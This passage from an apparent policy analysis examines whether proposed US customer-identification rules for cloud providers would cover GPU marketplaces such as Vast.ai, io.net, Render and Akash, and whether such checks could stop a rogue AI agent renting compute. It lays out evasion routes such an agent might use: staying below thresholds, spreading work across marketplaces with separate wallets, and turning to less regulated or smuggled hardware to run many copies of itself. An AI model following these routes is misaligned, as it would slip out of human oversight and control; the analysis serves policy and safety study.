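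The word "marketplace" does not appear among the definitions, but they are broad. A US provider is any US person that offers a service on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Free trials and whole physical machines count. A foreign reseller is a foreign person who opens an account with a cloud provider in order to sell the service on. Applied to the four marketplaces, the definitions would probably work like this:

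| Marketplace | Who would have to identify foreign tenants |
|---|---|
| Vast.ai | The company. There is some doubt about machines abroad that foreigners own, because the duties concern services that are owned by Americans or operate in the United States. |
| io.net | The company, with the same doubt about foreign machines. |
| Render | Probably not the Cayman foundation directly. If it rented GPUs from an American supplier and resold them, the supplier would have to make sure that the foundation checked its customers. |
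| Akash | Overclock Labs for Console. For a lease made from the command line, an American host might count as the provider. A foreign host with its own machine abroad would be outside the rule. |

Render's original network would not be covered, because artists there can't run software of their own choosing. An American with one gaming computer on Akash might be covered, and would then need a written customer identification programme and have to submit an annual certification to the department. The programme could be proportionate to the provider's size, but it would still be a strange burden for someone earning a few dollars a day.

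Under the reseller provisions, if an American supplier learned that a foreign reseller wasn't checking its customers and hadn't fixed the problem, the supplier would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A foreign marketplace that depended on American data centres could lose much of its supply.

The proposal has not become law. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, marked it as not enacted in a copy from March 2025, and there appears to have been no final rule since. The part that would have made providers report foreigners who trained large models rested on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identification requirements are based on an order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still finish them without new legislation. For now, no general American rule requires a GPU marketplace to know who its tenants are.

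### Ordinary customers and less regulated hosts

One objection to mandatory identity checks is that nearly all the people who would have to show a passport are students, artists and small companies renting a GPU for an afternoon. Some live in places where it is dangerous to leave a record of what they run, and hackers can steal the identity documents a marketplace collects. The customers the rule is meant to stop can also switch to a host that doesn't check identity.

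The AI policy researchers Heim and Egan (2023) offered a partial answer in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, shortly before the proposal appeared. They point out that a provider can restrict or shut off rented computing at any time, which a seller of chips cannot do after delivery. Providers also already measure each customer's use for billing. Heim and Egan recommend identifying only customers above a high threshold, and support a starting point of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training one model.

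This is a good answer for the companies Heim and Egan had in mind, which train the most advanced models, but it fails for a rogue agent. Two A100s running at full speed would take about 5,000 years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A threshold low enough to catch the agent would also cover nearly everyone else who rents a large GPU.

A marketplace could instead ask for identification only when it sees a warning sign, such as a false-looking identity, a complaint from a victim, or several new accounts funded from one wallet. The Commerce Department's proposal includes a version of this idea, since it would let the department exempt providers with a good programme for detecting and deterring abuse. Most customers would never be asked for identification. An agent that behaved like them wouldn't be asked either until somebody complained, but the check would make it harder for the agent to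 return under another name.

An agent could also spread its work across marketplaces so that none saw enough to be suspicious. Heim and Egan expect human customers to try this with large training jobs. They suggest a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It might work with banned wallets or stolen cards, but it wouldn't match an agent that used a different wallet or card on each marketplace.

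Heim and Egan warn that if the United States acts alone, some customers will turn to less regulated countries and some cloud companies may move there too, so they urge it to agree on common rules with other governments. Sanctions could add pressure on hosts that deliberately accept banned customers, but Aeza's move to Hypercore suggests that hosts can escape some of that pressure.

Less regulated hosts may have trouble getting the hardware. A bulletproof host in Russia can't lawfully buy the A100s and H100s that an agent would want. Smugglers get around export controls on a large scale. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An agent could probably find two GPUs outside the regulated market, but it might still struggle to find enough to run thousands of copies of itself.
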